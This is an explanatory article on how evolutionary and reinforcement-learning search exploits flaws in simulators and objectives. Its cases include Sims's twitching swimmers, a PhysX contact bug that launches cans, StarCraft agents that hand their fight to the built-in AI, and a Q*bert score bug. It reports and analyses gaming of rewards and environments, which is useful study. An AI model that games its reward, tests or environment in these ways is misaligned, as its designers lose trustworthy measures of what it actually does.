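# How evolutionary and reinforcement learning search exploits flaws in simulators

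## What counts as exploiting a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how a world changes in response to actions, and engineers use it in place of the real thing. Researchers who want a robot to walk or an animated creature to swim often use an automatic search, which tries many candidate behaviours in the simulator, scores each one and builds on those that score well. The search sometimes finds a simulator exploit, which is a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator departs from the world or the rules it was meant to represent.

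Search algorithms have been exploiting flaws in simulators for at least three decades. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows block-built animals that evolved to swim, walk and jump, and includes outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating". Such stories spread mostly by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathered first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to other kinds of machine learning. Both collections also include behaviours that look like simulator exploits but have quite different causes, and popular retellings tend not to distinguish between them.

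### What a simulator computes

Most of the simulators in these stories represent solid bodies that move and touch. The physics engine, such as MuJoCo or PhysX, is the part of the program that computes motion, forces and collisions. It stores the position and velocity of every body. At each time step, a small slice of simulated time, it adds up the forces on each body (gravity, friction, the torque of a motor at a joint), calculates the resulting accelerations, and updates the positions and velocities. It also checks for collisions and applies forces to push colliding bodies apart. Sims's engine typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second.

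The engine computes the simulation only at discrete time steps, and it uses approximate formulas for contact, friction and fluids. Sims, for instance, simulated water as a force resisting each moving surface, without modeling the flow of the water itself. Simulators therefore differ from the real world by design as well as by mistake.

Researchers accept this because physical trials are slow. One of Sims's runs might take 300 creatures through 100 generations, which comes to as many as 30,000 trials of about ten seconds each. With real bodies, that would mean more than three days of continuous testing, plus the time to build every body. A parallel computer with 32 processors took around three hours. Lehman and colleagues also give speed as the general reason, because physics simulations often run much faster than real time, which lets researchers run many more generations. Simulated trials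 are also cheap and safe, since a fall breaks no motors and injures nobody. This matters a lot early in training, when most candidates fall.

Some newer simulators contain no hand-written physics. These learned simulators, also called world models, are neural networks that researchers train to predict what happens next and then use as training environments. A behaviour can depend on their prediction errors in the same way that it can depend on bugs in a hand-written simulator.

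### How search raises a score

An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate solutions, scores them and builds the next generation from the best. Sims describes a population of several hundred creatures, each of which a computer tests on a task such as swimming. The computer selects the most successful creatures, then copies, combines and randomly mutates their "genes", which are coded instructions for growing a body, to make the next generation. The score is called fitness, and the researcher chooses how to calculate it. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues suggest that an intuitive choice is the distance the robot walks before it falls.

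Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent chooses its actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Dharna and colleagues use the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal and negative reward for breaking the mug. Reward plays the same role in reinforcement learning as fitness does in evolutionary search, and the term "objective" covers both.

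Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning optimise a score and have no other description of what the designer wants. For example, the designer of a walking robot may have legs, balance and a steady gait in mind but score only the distance travelled. If one candidate walks ten metres and another slides ten metres because of a fault in the friction code, they receive the same score, and it is an observer who later calls the second one cheating.

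### Three outcomes and a test

When a search finds an unexpected behaviour that scores well, the behaviour is a simulator exploit if it would no longer score well in a correct simulation. If it would still score well but the designer would reject it, it is an objective exploit, because the score omits something the designer wanted. If it would still score well and the designer would accept it, it is a legitimate surprise and nothing needs repair. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into similar categories: unintended debugging, misspecified fitness functions, and solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations.

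The best-known objective exploit comes from Sims's first attempts to evolve walking. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, turning the potential energy of their starting position into speed. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Growing taller raised the score without any need for limbs or control. A rigid column that tips over about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so a ten-metre column averages half a metre per second over ten seconds, and doubling its height doubles that speed.

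The simulator modelled these falls correctly. Real towers fall the same way, and the falling creatures would have been just as successful in a more accurate engine, so Sims had to change the test procedure. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle force until each body's centre of mass stopped falling, and only then began to reward movement.

Peter Krčah's paper *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) presents a method for evolving robot bodies and controllers together. Lehman and colleagues report that he ran into the problem twice when he tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall static tower, which scored highly without moving. He then scored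 them by the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones. Video showed that they were long thin poles with a few large blocks at the top. Instead of jumping, each one kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, so the block that had started lowest ended up high above the floor.

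Here too the physics was sound, and the flaw was in one detail of the measure. If the score had tracked whichever part was lowest at each moment, the somersault would have earned almost nothing, because the head of the pole was near the ground by then. Krčah had designed this second measure in direct response to an earlier loophole, but it introduced a new one.

A search can exploit a simulator even when the objective may be exactly right. Sims wanted fast swimmers and rewarded swimming speed, but some of his creatures gained speed by twitching small body parts until errors in the engine's arithmetic gave them energy. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and they did so by riding boxes across the floor, because the simulated agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. Changing the objective would be the wrong fix in both cases,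 since the creatures and the seekers did what the researchers wanted, but by means that no real body has. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments by the fix each needs. A flawed reward generally calls for a change in what the agent is rewarded for, while a flawed environment usually calls for a bug fix or a new constraint in the environment.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

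A strange-looking result can also be a good one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. Before any damage occurred, they ran an evolutionary search in a simulation of the robot and stored about 13,000 different gaits. A damaged robot could then try promising stored gaits until one worked well enough in reality.

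To get variety, the search kept the fastest gait it could find for every combination of six numbers, which were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team assumed no gait could have all six at 0%, but the search found one. The video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The flip did not spoil the result because the scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so that it judged the settled gait rather than the starting position.

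By the test above, this gait looks like a legitimate surprise. Pushing against the floor with a leg joint requires no error in the physics, so the gait would probably keep its score in a correct simulation. This is uncertain because Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot and mention no trial of the gait on the physical one. The team also had some reason to accept the gait, since they had asked for walking without foot contact and it could be useful if the robot lost the use of its feet.

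Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call the elbow gait an exploit. They compare it to a simulated humanoid that fell over and propelled itself along on its hips after researchers removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The label has some basis for the humanoid, because the usual version of that task keeps the robot more or less upright. It is harder to defend for the six-legged robot, which followed its instructions and, given the purpose of the project, their intent. The disagreement is about what the designers wanted, so checking the physics would not settle it.

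Press accounts have also caused confusion about whether a behavior was found in software or on a physical robot. Splinter's *Scientists maimed robots — but it was for a good cause* says the researchers challenged "one of their hexapods", which after some trial and error "figured out" that it could flip over and walk on its knees. The search that found this gait ran in software, but a reader would naturally picture a physical robot.

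### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test depends on knowing what a correct simulation would do, which is sometimes unclear when the simulator doesn't model a physical system. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a research benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of a small army. In early experiments, rising rewards suggested that training was going well. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", after which the game's built-in AI took over the units and fought the battle competently.

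Whether this behaviour would still score in a correct simulation depends on what "correct" means. If it means faithful to the software as it stood, the behaviour would still score and is an objective exploit, because the reward did not require the learning agents to do the fighting themselves. If it means faithful to the contest the researchers had in mind, the handover would never happen and the behaviour is a simulator exploit. Dharna and colleagues file the case under environmental weaknesses because the researchers changed the boundary logic. They add that they would have filed it under reward functions had the researchers penalised the handover instead. In their view, rewards and constraints together specify a task, which makes the boundary between the two categories "necessarily fuzzy".

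Sorting behaviours by the repair they prompted is convenient for a catalogue but odd as a definition, because whether a behaviour counts as an exploit then depends on what someone did about it later. This is less of a problem when the simulator models a physical system, because the real system determines what correct behaviour is, and one can in principle build the robot and check.

### Accident or expectation

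Every simulator has errors, and some behaviours depend on them. These cases may be occasional accidents, each caused by a careless line of code that somebody then fixed. If so, exploits should become rare as engines mature, and a stronger search, meaning one that tries more candidates or directs them better towards a higher score, should find them no more often than a weaker one. Alternatively, a search that keeps whatever scores highest may tend to find the places where the simulator's errors raise the score. Exploits should then also appear in carefully built engines and in learned simulators, and should become more common or more severe as search strength grows.

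Anecdotes alone cannot show whether simulator exploits are occasional accidents or what one should expect from strong search over an imperfect model. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", but they chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers had sent in after a call for anecdotes. Researchers did not send in uneventful runs, so the collection cannot show how often surprises occur. The paper proposes a survey to measure this.

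## How a physics engine gives away free energy

A real body cannot speed up unless it gets energy from somewhere, such as a muscle, a motor or a fall. Most physics engines do not enforce that law directly. They apply update rules at every time step, and energy stays roughly constant only while the rules are accurate. When they are inaccurate, a simulated body can end a step with more energy than it started with, without its motors doing any work. A search that rewards speed or height will keep a behaviour that produces such a gain if the gain is large enough to justify what the body must do to get it.

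### Fast motion and the time step

At each time step, the engine calculates where a body will be h seconds later, a process called numerical integration. The simplest method is explicit Euler, which dates from the mid-eighteenth century according to *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (2026). Explicit Euler holds the body's starting velocity and acceleration constant throughout the step. This works well when a body moves slowly but badly for a limb that changes direction many times a second. Sims's engine first used a simple Euler method, as Lehman and colleagues report, and its errors gave his twitching swimmers their extra speed.

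A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position and v its velocity. The spring pulls the weight back with an acceleration of ω²x, where ω measures how quickly it oscillates. At ω = 1 radian per second a full swing takes about six seconds, and at ω = 10 it takes about 0.6 seconds. Explicit Euler computes the new position x′ and new velocity v′ as follows:

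x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², where the first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy stored in the spring. Substituting the new values gives:

v′² + ω²x′² = v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²

The two terms containing xv cancel, which leaves:

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

A real spring would keep the energy constant, but the simulated one multiplies it by 1 + h²ω² at every step. This happens wherever the weight is in its swing, so the errors never average out. The gain is also visible on a graph of v against ωx, where the true motion traces a circle but each Euler step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside it.

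With a time step h of 0.01 seconds, one simulated second contains 100 steps. At ω = 1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.0001¹⁰⁰ in that second, a gain of about 1%. At ω = 10, the factor is 1.01¹⁰⁰, a gain of about 170%. At ω = 30, or nearly five swings a second, the energy grows by a factor of about 5,500. As long as hω is small, the growth rate is roughly hω² per second, so doubling ω quadruples the growth rate, while halving the time step only halves it.

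These figures do not transfer directly to a swimming creature's limb, which a motor drives and water slows, but the formula can include drag. If drag slows the weight with an acceleration of bv, the average factor per step becomes 1 − hb + h²ω², and the weight gains energy whenever hω² is greater than b. *An Unconditionally Stable First-Order Constraint Solver for Multibody Systems* (2019) plots a case with very stiff springs and very short steps in which hω² equals 10. Explicit Euler was clearly unstable at b = 1 and "somewhat more stable" at b = 10, where the formula predicts that gain and loss balance. It was stable at b = 200,000 but unstable again at 210,000, because drag that strong reverses the velocity in a single step and makes it larger than before. A light limb in simulated water could gain energy in this way too, since the drag on it is large relative to its mass.

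### What better integrators change

Semi-implicit Euler, which is also called symplectic Euler, differs from the explicit method in one symbol. It computes the new velocity first and then uses that velocity to update the position:

v′ = v − hω²x and x′ = x + hv′

The same kind of algebra shows that v² + ω²x² − hω²xv now stays exactly constant. The true energy still rises and falls within each swing, but only by a fraction of about hω/2 in either direction. For h = 0.01 and ω = 10, that is about 5%, compared with a gain of 170% every second with the other method. Both methods are first-order, so halving the step roughly halves the accumulated error. The order of the two updates prevents the steady energy gain and requires no extra computation.

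The conserved quantity keeps the energy bounded only while hω is less than 2. *An Unconditionally Stable First-Order Constraint Solver for Multibody Systems* shows semi-implicit Euler remaining stable on a spring with an hω of 1 and failing on a stiffer one with an hω of about 3.2. At a time step of 0.01 seconds, the limit is about 32 swings a second. Most limbs move far more slowly than that, but the stiff springs that some engines use to represent contact can easily exceed the limit.

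More accurate formulas, such as the popular fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4), help in a different way. RK4 samples the acceleration four times in each step. *Interactive Physically-Based Simulation of Roadheader Robot* (2022), which describes a simulator for a tunnelling machine, compares several integrators on the same system. RK4 conserved energy well in short runs but poorly in long ones, while the drift of symplectic Euler settled within a small range. *Simpson variational integrator for nonlinear systems* (2025) reports a similar result for a double pendulum, where RK4's energy error grew with the length of the simulation. Slow drift may not matter much in a search whose trials last ten seconds, as Sims's did. How the method behaves under the most violent motion a creature can produce probably matters more.

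An adaptive integrator changes the time step as it runs. It estimates the error of each step, for example by comparing one full step with two half steps, and shortens the step when the estimate is too large. If an adaptive version of explicit Euler kept hω at 0.01, a motion at ω = 10 would have a step of one millisecond and gain about 10% more energy a second instead of 170%. Faster twitching would still gain energy more quickly, but the growth rate would rise in proportion to ω instead of ω², and the simulation would take longer to run.

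Adjusting the time step automatically works only if the rule for choosing it responds to the actual error. Lehman and colleagues describe a soft-robot simulator that set its time step by the number of cells in the body, on the assumption that larger bodies were less stable. Evolution produced bodies with very few cells, for which the simulator took long steps, and these bodies gained energy from contact with the ground.

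### Overlap and the push that follows

Simulated bodies move in jumps, one per time step. A body travelling at 5 metres per second covers 20 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so it can be clear of a wall at one step and inside it at the next. An engine that checks for contact only at the end of each step can miss a thin wall. When it finds an overlap, it pushes the bodies apart.

If the overlap has depth d and the engine removes all of it in one step of length h, the bodies must separate at a speed of d/h. For an overlap of 21.5 mm and a step of 4 ms, that is about 5.4 metres per second, the speed an object reaches after falling roughly 1.5 metres. The bodies gain this kinetic energy without any motor supplying it. Doubling the overlap would double the speed and quadruple the energy.

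Engines differ in how quickly they push. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, explain that PhysX treats contact as a hard constraint and separates overlapping bodies within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. MuJoCo treats contact as a soft constraint and removes the overlap over several steps, with a time constant that controls the pace. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, point out the cost of softness: bodies sink into each other in ways that real ones do not. (OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which trained in MuJoCo, learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls.)

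A soft contact behaves like a spring, so making it stiffer brings back the limit on the time step. MuJoCo rejects time constants shorter than two time steps. When Zhou and colleagues switched off this check and tried shorter time constants, the simulation diverged.

### The can and the basket

The overlap of 21.5 mm comes from Zhou and colleagues' audit of simulated robot benchmarks. Their main case was the benchmark in *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), which has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and runs on PhysX. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and released it. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

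To study such cases, the team built SimuGuard, which records every physics step and flags objects that leave a contact faster than the robot or gravity could have moved them. It can also replay an episode exactly, or with one setting changed. On the can task it flagged 99 launches, which the team calls contact artifacts. PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm at these moments, but there was no real overlap. In the 35 episodes the team traced, the two pieces started the step a median of 15 mm apart, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it.

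The can's velocity changed by 4.36 metres per second, fairly close to the 5.4 that d/h predicts. The formula estimates the typical velocity change and can be far too low in individual cases. The can that reached 22 metres per second had a reported overlap of 27.5 mm, which should have produced only about 6.9 metres per second. It gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift the 10-gram can about 24 metres.

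Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to one constant in PhysX 5.3.1. The engine finds the distance between two shapes with GJK, a standard algorithm that works through a series of points, segments and triangles. The code discards a triangle as degenerate, meaning its corners lie almost on a line, when the square of twice its area is no larger than 2⁻²³. This number describes the rounding error of the computer's number format and is unrelated to the size of the objects. With lengths in metres, the code discards even a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 1.8 cm long. One of the basket wall pieces involved measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

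The algorithm discards a good triangle, stops early, and returns points that are not the closest ones. The next stage chooses the wrong face of one piece and measures the distance from there, so it reports an overlap equal to the real gap plus the thickness of that piece.

PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards triangles of the same shape only when their sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. In tests outside the simulator, this smaller threshold removed all 20 false contacts and left four real ones unchanged. The team then changed the threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran LingBot-VA on five container tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to none.

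Improvements to a physics engine reduce exploits only for people who install the new version. The engine's maker had already changed the faulty constant, but the benchmark still ran the older version. SAPIEN, which RoboTwin uses to run PhysX, still included version 5.3.1 in releases the researchers checked.

The change may also affect which policy looks best. A policy called HyVLA ranked first among five models in RoboTwin as released, but fourth on a physical robot. The ranking in the repaired engine matched the one on the robot. This is weak evidence, because the robot ranking rests on 30 trials per model. In a later run of 200 episodes in the repaired engine, HyVLA and LingBot-VA both succeeded 98% of the time.

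### How violently the engines respond

In a separate stress test, Zhou and colleagues removed the robot and placed the can at rest in 300 positions in and around the basket, nearly all of which had the can actually overlapping the basket. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
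| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default (time constant 20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

The difference between PhysX and MuJoCo depends heavily on their settings. With harder contacts, MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of positions, and with a low enough speed limit, PhysX never threw it. Which engine threw the can faster also depended on how deeply it overlapped the basket floor. When the can started 10 mm deep, it left at no more than 0.04 metres per second in PhysX and at 0.24 in MuJoCo. At 20 mm, it left at 4.20 in PhysX and 1.05 in MuJoCo.

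More solver iterations, which normally make a simulation more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed in PhysX, probably because the solver then enforces the separation more thoroughly. Keeping the 1 metre per second limit on separation speed for whole episodes lowered LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task from 90% to 50%.

The test starts from overlaps, so it does not show how often they arise in normal use. In ordinary runs of two benchmarks based on MuJoCo, the audit found artifacts in 2 of 400 episodes and 5 of 300, none faster than 1.6 metres per second. These benchmarks used different tasks and policies, so the engine may not account for the whole difference. One of them, LIBERO, does contain overlaps, with 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states placing objects partly inside the floor or table.

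The smaller threshold removes false overlaps, but PhysX still responds violently to real ones. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, producing a real overlap of up to 32 mm. The light cube shot away at 63 metres per second, nearly five times the maximum speed a fall in that scene could produce. The smaller threshold made no difference. In MuJoCo, nothing in the same scene moved faster than a fall would allow.

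### Overflow, rounding and shortcuts

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and an engine can give wrong results when a value doesn't fit. For example, a 16-bit counter that passes 65,535 starts again at zero. In a simulation of aircraft landings that Lehman and colleagues describe, enormous braking forces were computed as zero, so the landings earned a perfect score for gentleness. They call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so the return to zero probably happened in an integer or in a conversion to one.

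Rounding can also create motion. In the single-precision format that many engines use, neighbouring numbers around 10,000 are about 0.00098 apart, so a body 10,000 metres from the origin can move only in jumps of about 0.98 mm. At 0.2 metres per second and a time step of 4 ms, the body should move 0.8 mm per step, but the computer rounds this up and the body travels 22% too fast. At 0.1 metres per second, the computer rounds the movement down to zero.

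Other errors come from deliberate shortcuts. Real friction can usually resist sliding equally well in every direction, so a graph of its limit is a circle. He and colleagues explain that many engines replace the circle with a polygon to make the equations easier to solve, and that friction may then no longer line up with the direction of sliding. If an engine uses a square whose corners touch the circle, friction is about 29% too weak in the directions that point to the middle of each side. A search that rewarded a robot for sliding boxes quickly could therefore favor pushes in those directions.

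### Policies that did not look for the error

LingBot-VA and HyVLA learned by imitating demonstrations from the simulator whose engine threw their cans. No trial-and-error search adjusted either policy to raise its score there. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) explains that LingBot-VA's developers trained it for RoboTwin on 2,500 demonstrations from tidy scenes and 25,000 from randomised ones. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), Tencent's report on HyVLA, also describes supervised training on RoboTwin demonstrations. HyVLA's recipe includes a reinforcement learning stage, but that stage is for physical robots and uses corrections that human operators make on them.

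The errors happen to these policies by accident and mostly harm them. Across the five container tasks, an artifact appeared in 40 of LingBot-VA's failures and 19 of its successes. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on the speed of the push, 21 of those failures became successes and 10 of those successes became failures. The errors sometimes help, for instance when an ejected can lands back in the basket.

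A search that trained in the same engine would reinforce behaviour that led to the 10 lucky successes and discourage behaviour that led to the 21 unlucky failures, so over time the surviving errors would be those that help it succeed. This is an inference from how search works. Zhou and colleagues ran no such training, and they distinguish the errors they studied, which distort evaluation, from bugs that agents exploit while learning.

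Some of the audit's findings support the inference. SimuGuard could reproduce launches exactly by replaying the recorded actions from the start, so the errors are repeatable effects of the robot's actions. The launch of the light cube needs only a heavy object and a light one, an arrangement that a search could easily come across.

The can's launches look harder to exploit. In the episode with the fastest launch, the false contact depended on data that PhysX had stored five steps earlier. When LingBot-VA took over one second before the first launch in 21 failed episodes, with the physics unchanged, it succeeded in 10 of them because its actions are partly random and often avoided the error. Small variations in movement would also often prevent a policy optimised to launch the can from triggering the error. The incentive to throw the can depends on the reward. Gentle placement already succeeds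 most of the time on these tasks, so a search would gain little from throwing, whereas a reward for distance would strongly favour a 1.55-metre throw.

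## First-hand reports from digital evolution

Digital evolution is the study of evolutionary processes that run inside a computer. Many researchers in the field have a story about a run that produced something they did not want. Lehman and colleagues asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The journal version appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

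Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who saw the behaviour also signed the account of it. The offer of co-authorship also gave researchers a reason to send in their most striking story. Lehman and colleagues call the collection fact-checked but do not explain how they checked it. Readers can partly check some of the older cases against papers from the time.

Most of the simulator exploits appear under the heading "unintended debugging", which also covers bugs that no score depended on. In one such case, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in midair, and the search took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, which made the task harder. The successful controllers compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then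 whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

### Swimmers, jumpers and soft robots

Sims switched off gravity to test his swimmers. His published score used the creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so swimming in circles scored low. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. A twitching creature could do well on both measures because it gained energy as long as it twitched.

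Sims's 1994 technical description of the system lists the integrator as a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, an adaptive version of RK4, rather than the simple Euler method. This is compatible with the later account, since Lehman and colleagues say only that the engine used Euler at first. Sims probably published the repaired version, although neither he nor they say outright that the swimmers prompted the change.

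The 1994 description does not mention twitching swimmers either; those details come from the collection, 24 years later. In 1994, Sims warned in general terms that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. He added that this can be an amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical one.

Sims's jumping creatures depended on a different fault. One way Sims describes of scoring a jump is by the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reaches. A bug in the code that detects and responds to collisions threw some creatures into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers" when corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues do not say what was wrong in the code.

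The published engine shortens any time step that would let bodies overlap too deeply. Before scoring a creature, the program also runs a short simulation to push apart overlapping parts, and it gives zero fitness to creatures whose parts still overlap. Sims does not say whether he added any of these safeguards because of the jumpers.

With the exploits patched, he got the locomotion he wanted. Many swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, and some had many segments and swam like snakes. On land, creatures crawled like inchworms or walked on leg-like appendages. Jumping seemed to produce fewer strategies than swimming or walking, but simple jumpers evolved.

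Researchers who later used off-the-shelf engines also had difficulties. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, re-implemented Sims's work with an engine called MathEngine, on ordinary PCs instead of a parallel supercomputer. One stated purpose of their article is to highlight deficiencies in such engines and pitfalls in using them.

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes the soft robots that evolved to have very few cells. The team evolved bodies made of small cubic cells, usually in a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Two kinds of muscle cell swelled and shrank by 20% in opposite phases, and two kinds of passive cell, one soft and one stiff, supported them. The score was the distance the body's centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations.

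The long time steps let the bottom cells of these robots sink into the ground, and Lehman and colleagues report that the resulting push made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. In response, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum creature size, and adjusted the time step calculation so that bodies sank into the ground less.

The published results contain a variety of more plausible gaits. One group of robots arched its back like an inchworm, and another pushed off with a large hind leg. A third group, which the team named Jitter, also moved by bouncing, but these robots bounced the back sections of their long bodies, so they do not match the description of the tiny vibrating robots.

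One of the team's experiments penalised large bodies by multiplying the distance travelled by the fraction of the grid left empty, so a robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 cells kept 60% of its score. The original simulator was least accurate for small bodies. Without the repairs, the penalty and the flaw could both have pushed the search towards small bodies, and a researcher might have attributed the result to the penalty alone.

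### An aircraft brake, a wall and a heap of atoms

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake experiment was part of research on backup software. A critical system can run several versions of the same program and use the majority's output when one fails, but this only helps if the versions fail on different inputs. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, tried to evolve such versions instead of paying several teams of programmers to write them. He ran the search five times under each of 16 settings and tested the resulting 80 programs on 10,000 cases.

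In the simulated system, an incoming aircraft attaches to a cable that runs to two drums, and the program controls their braking pressure. The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. A good program stops them smoothly without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot.

Lehman and colleagues date the exploit to 1997. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The programs scored so well because of the overflow, which could turn an enormous braking force into zero.

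The account does not explain why these programs appeared to brake very efficiently, since an aircraft with no force on it would not slow down. Perhaps the overflow affected the force that the simulator used to calculate stress, while another part of the program still slowed the aircraft. Lehman and colleagues place the error in the calculation for the moment when the hook attaches to the cable, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

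In the video game *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), simulated robots evolve while somebody plays. Players put up walls around their robots to help them learn to navigate around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up the vertical walls and over the top. A little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, made this possible. Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula for the score, but the robots evidently gained from getting past the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls instead. The polished version of the game came out in 2005.

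William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search favored arrangements with lower energy under this model, and it placed all the atoms at the same point in space. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked in return why the physicists' model did not handle that case.

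The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same position. The next search again found arrangements with very low energy, but they violated another physical law, which Lehman and colleagues do not name. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Even a well-vetted model can fail in this way. Physicists would normally test an energy model on arrangements that resemble real carbon, where atoms keep some distance from each other, but the search could try any positions that the program accepted. Good performance on realistic structures is little evidence of what the formula returns when the distance between two atoms is zero.

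Lehman and colleagues classify Punch's case under misspecified fitness functions, since the energy model supplied the score. The model is an unusual simulator because it calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms but not their motion. Punch's case is still a simulator exploit by the test in the first section, because a correct model would give coinciding atoms a very high energy.

The same group of anecdotes includes a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The system is an objective exploit, because it met formal specifications that left out a limit on thickness, and nothing in the account suggests that the optics were wrong.

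### A record score in Q*bert

Researchers at the University of Freiburg applied evolution strategies, a decades-old type of evolutionary algorithm, to the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The policy received the screen pixels and chose the player's actions, and the objective was the game score. Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the search exploited.

In the first exploit, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awards points for killing the enemy but, for some reason, does not take away a life. The player can repeat this until the trial ends at 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes at 60 frames a second. People already knew about this bug.

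The second bug was new. If the player completes the first level in a certain sequence, the platforms blink and the player collects a huge number of points while moving around seemingly aimlessly, and the game does not move on to the next level. The search raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. Since the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, it must have started again from zero about nine times. The game's original developers did not know about the bug, but they had worked on a different version.

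Whether this counts as a simulator exploit depends on what the game was meant to represent, as with the StarCraft agents that handed control to the built-in AI. The Freiburg team wanted a high score in *Q\*bert* and got one. The score is genuine in that the program awarded it, but under the rules the developers presumably had in mind, the extra points come from a fault, because a player who completes a level should move on to the next.

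Researchers use Atari scores to compare learning algorithms. One record score was about 40 times the previous record, but most of the increase came from one bug, so the score is poor evidence that the algorithm had learned to play the rest of the game better than its rivals.

### How the repairs turned out

Sims, Cheney's team and the *NERO* developers corrected their programs, and the search then found behaviour they could use. In all three projects, a researcher could recognise proper movement by watching it, and realistic ways of moving also scored well, so the search could still find them once the exploit was removed.

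Punch's physicists had a harder problem. Their first patch prevented one impossible arrangement, but the model still gave low energies to other impossible arrangements. They were also looking for structures that nobody had seen before, so a wrong answer was harder to recognise unless it broke a physical law as plainly as the first one had. However, the physicists stopped after two violations, and a third version of the model might have worked.

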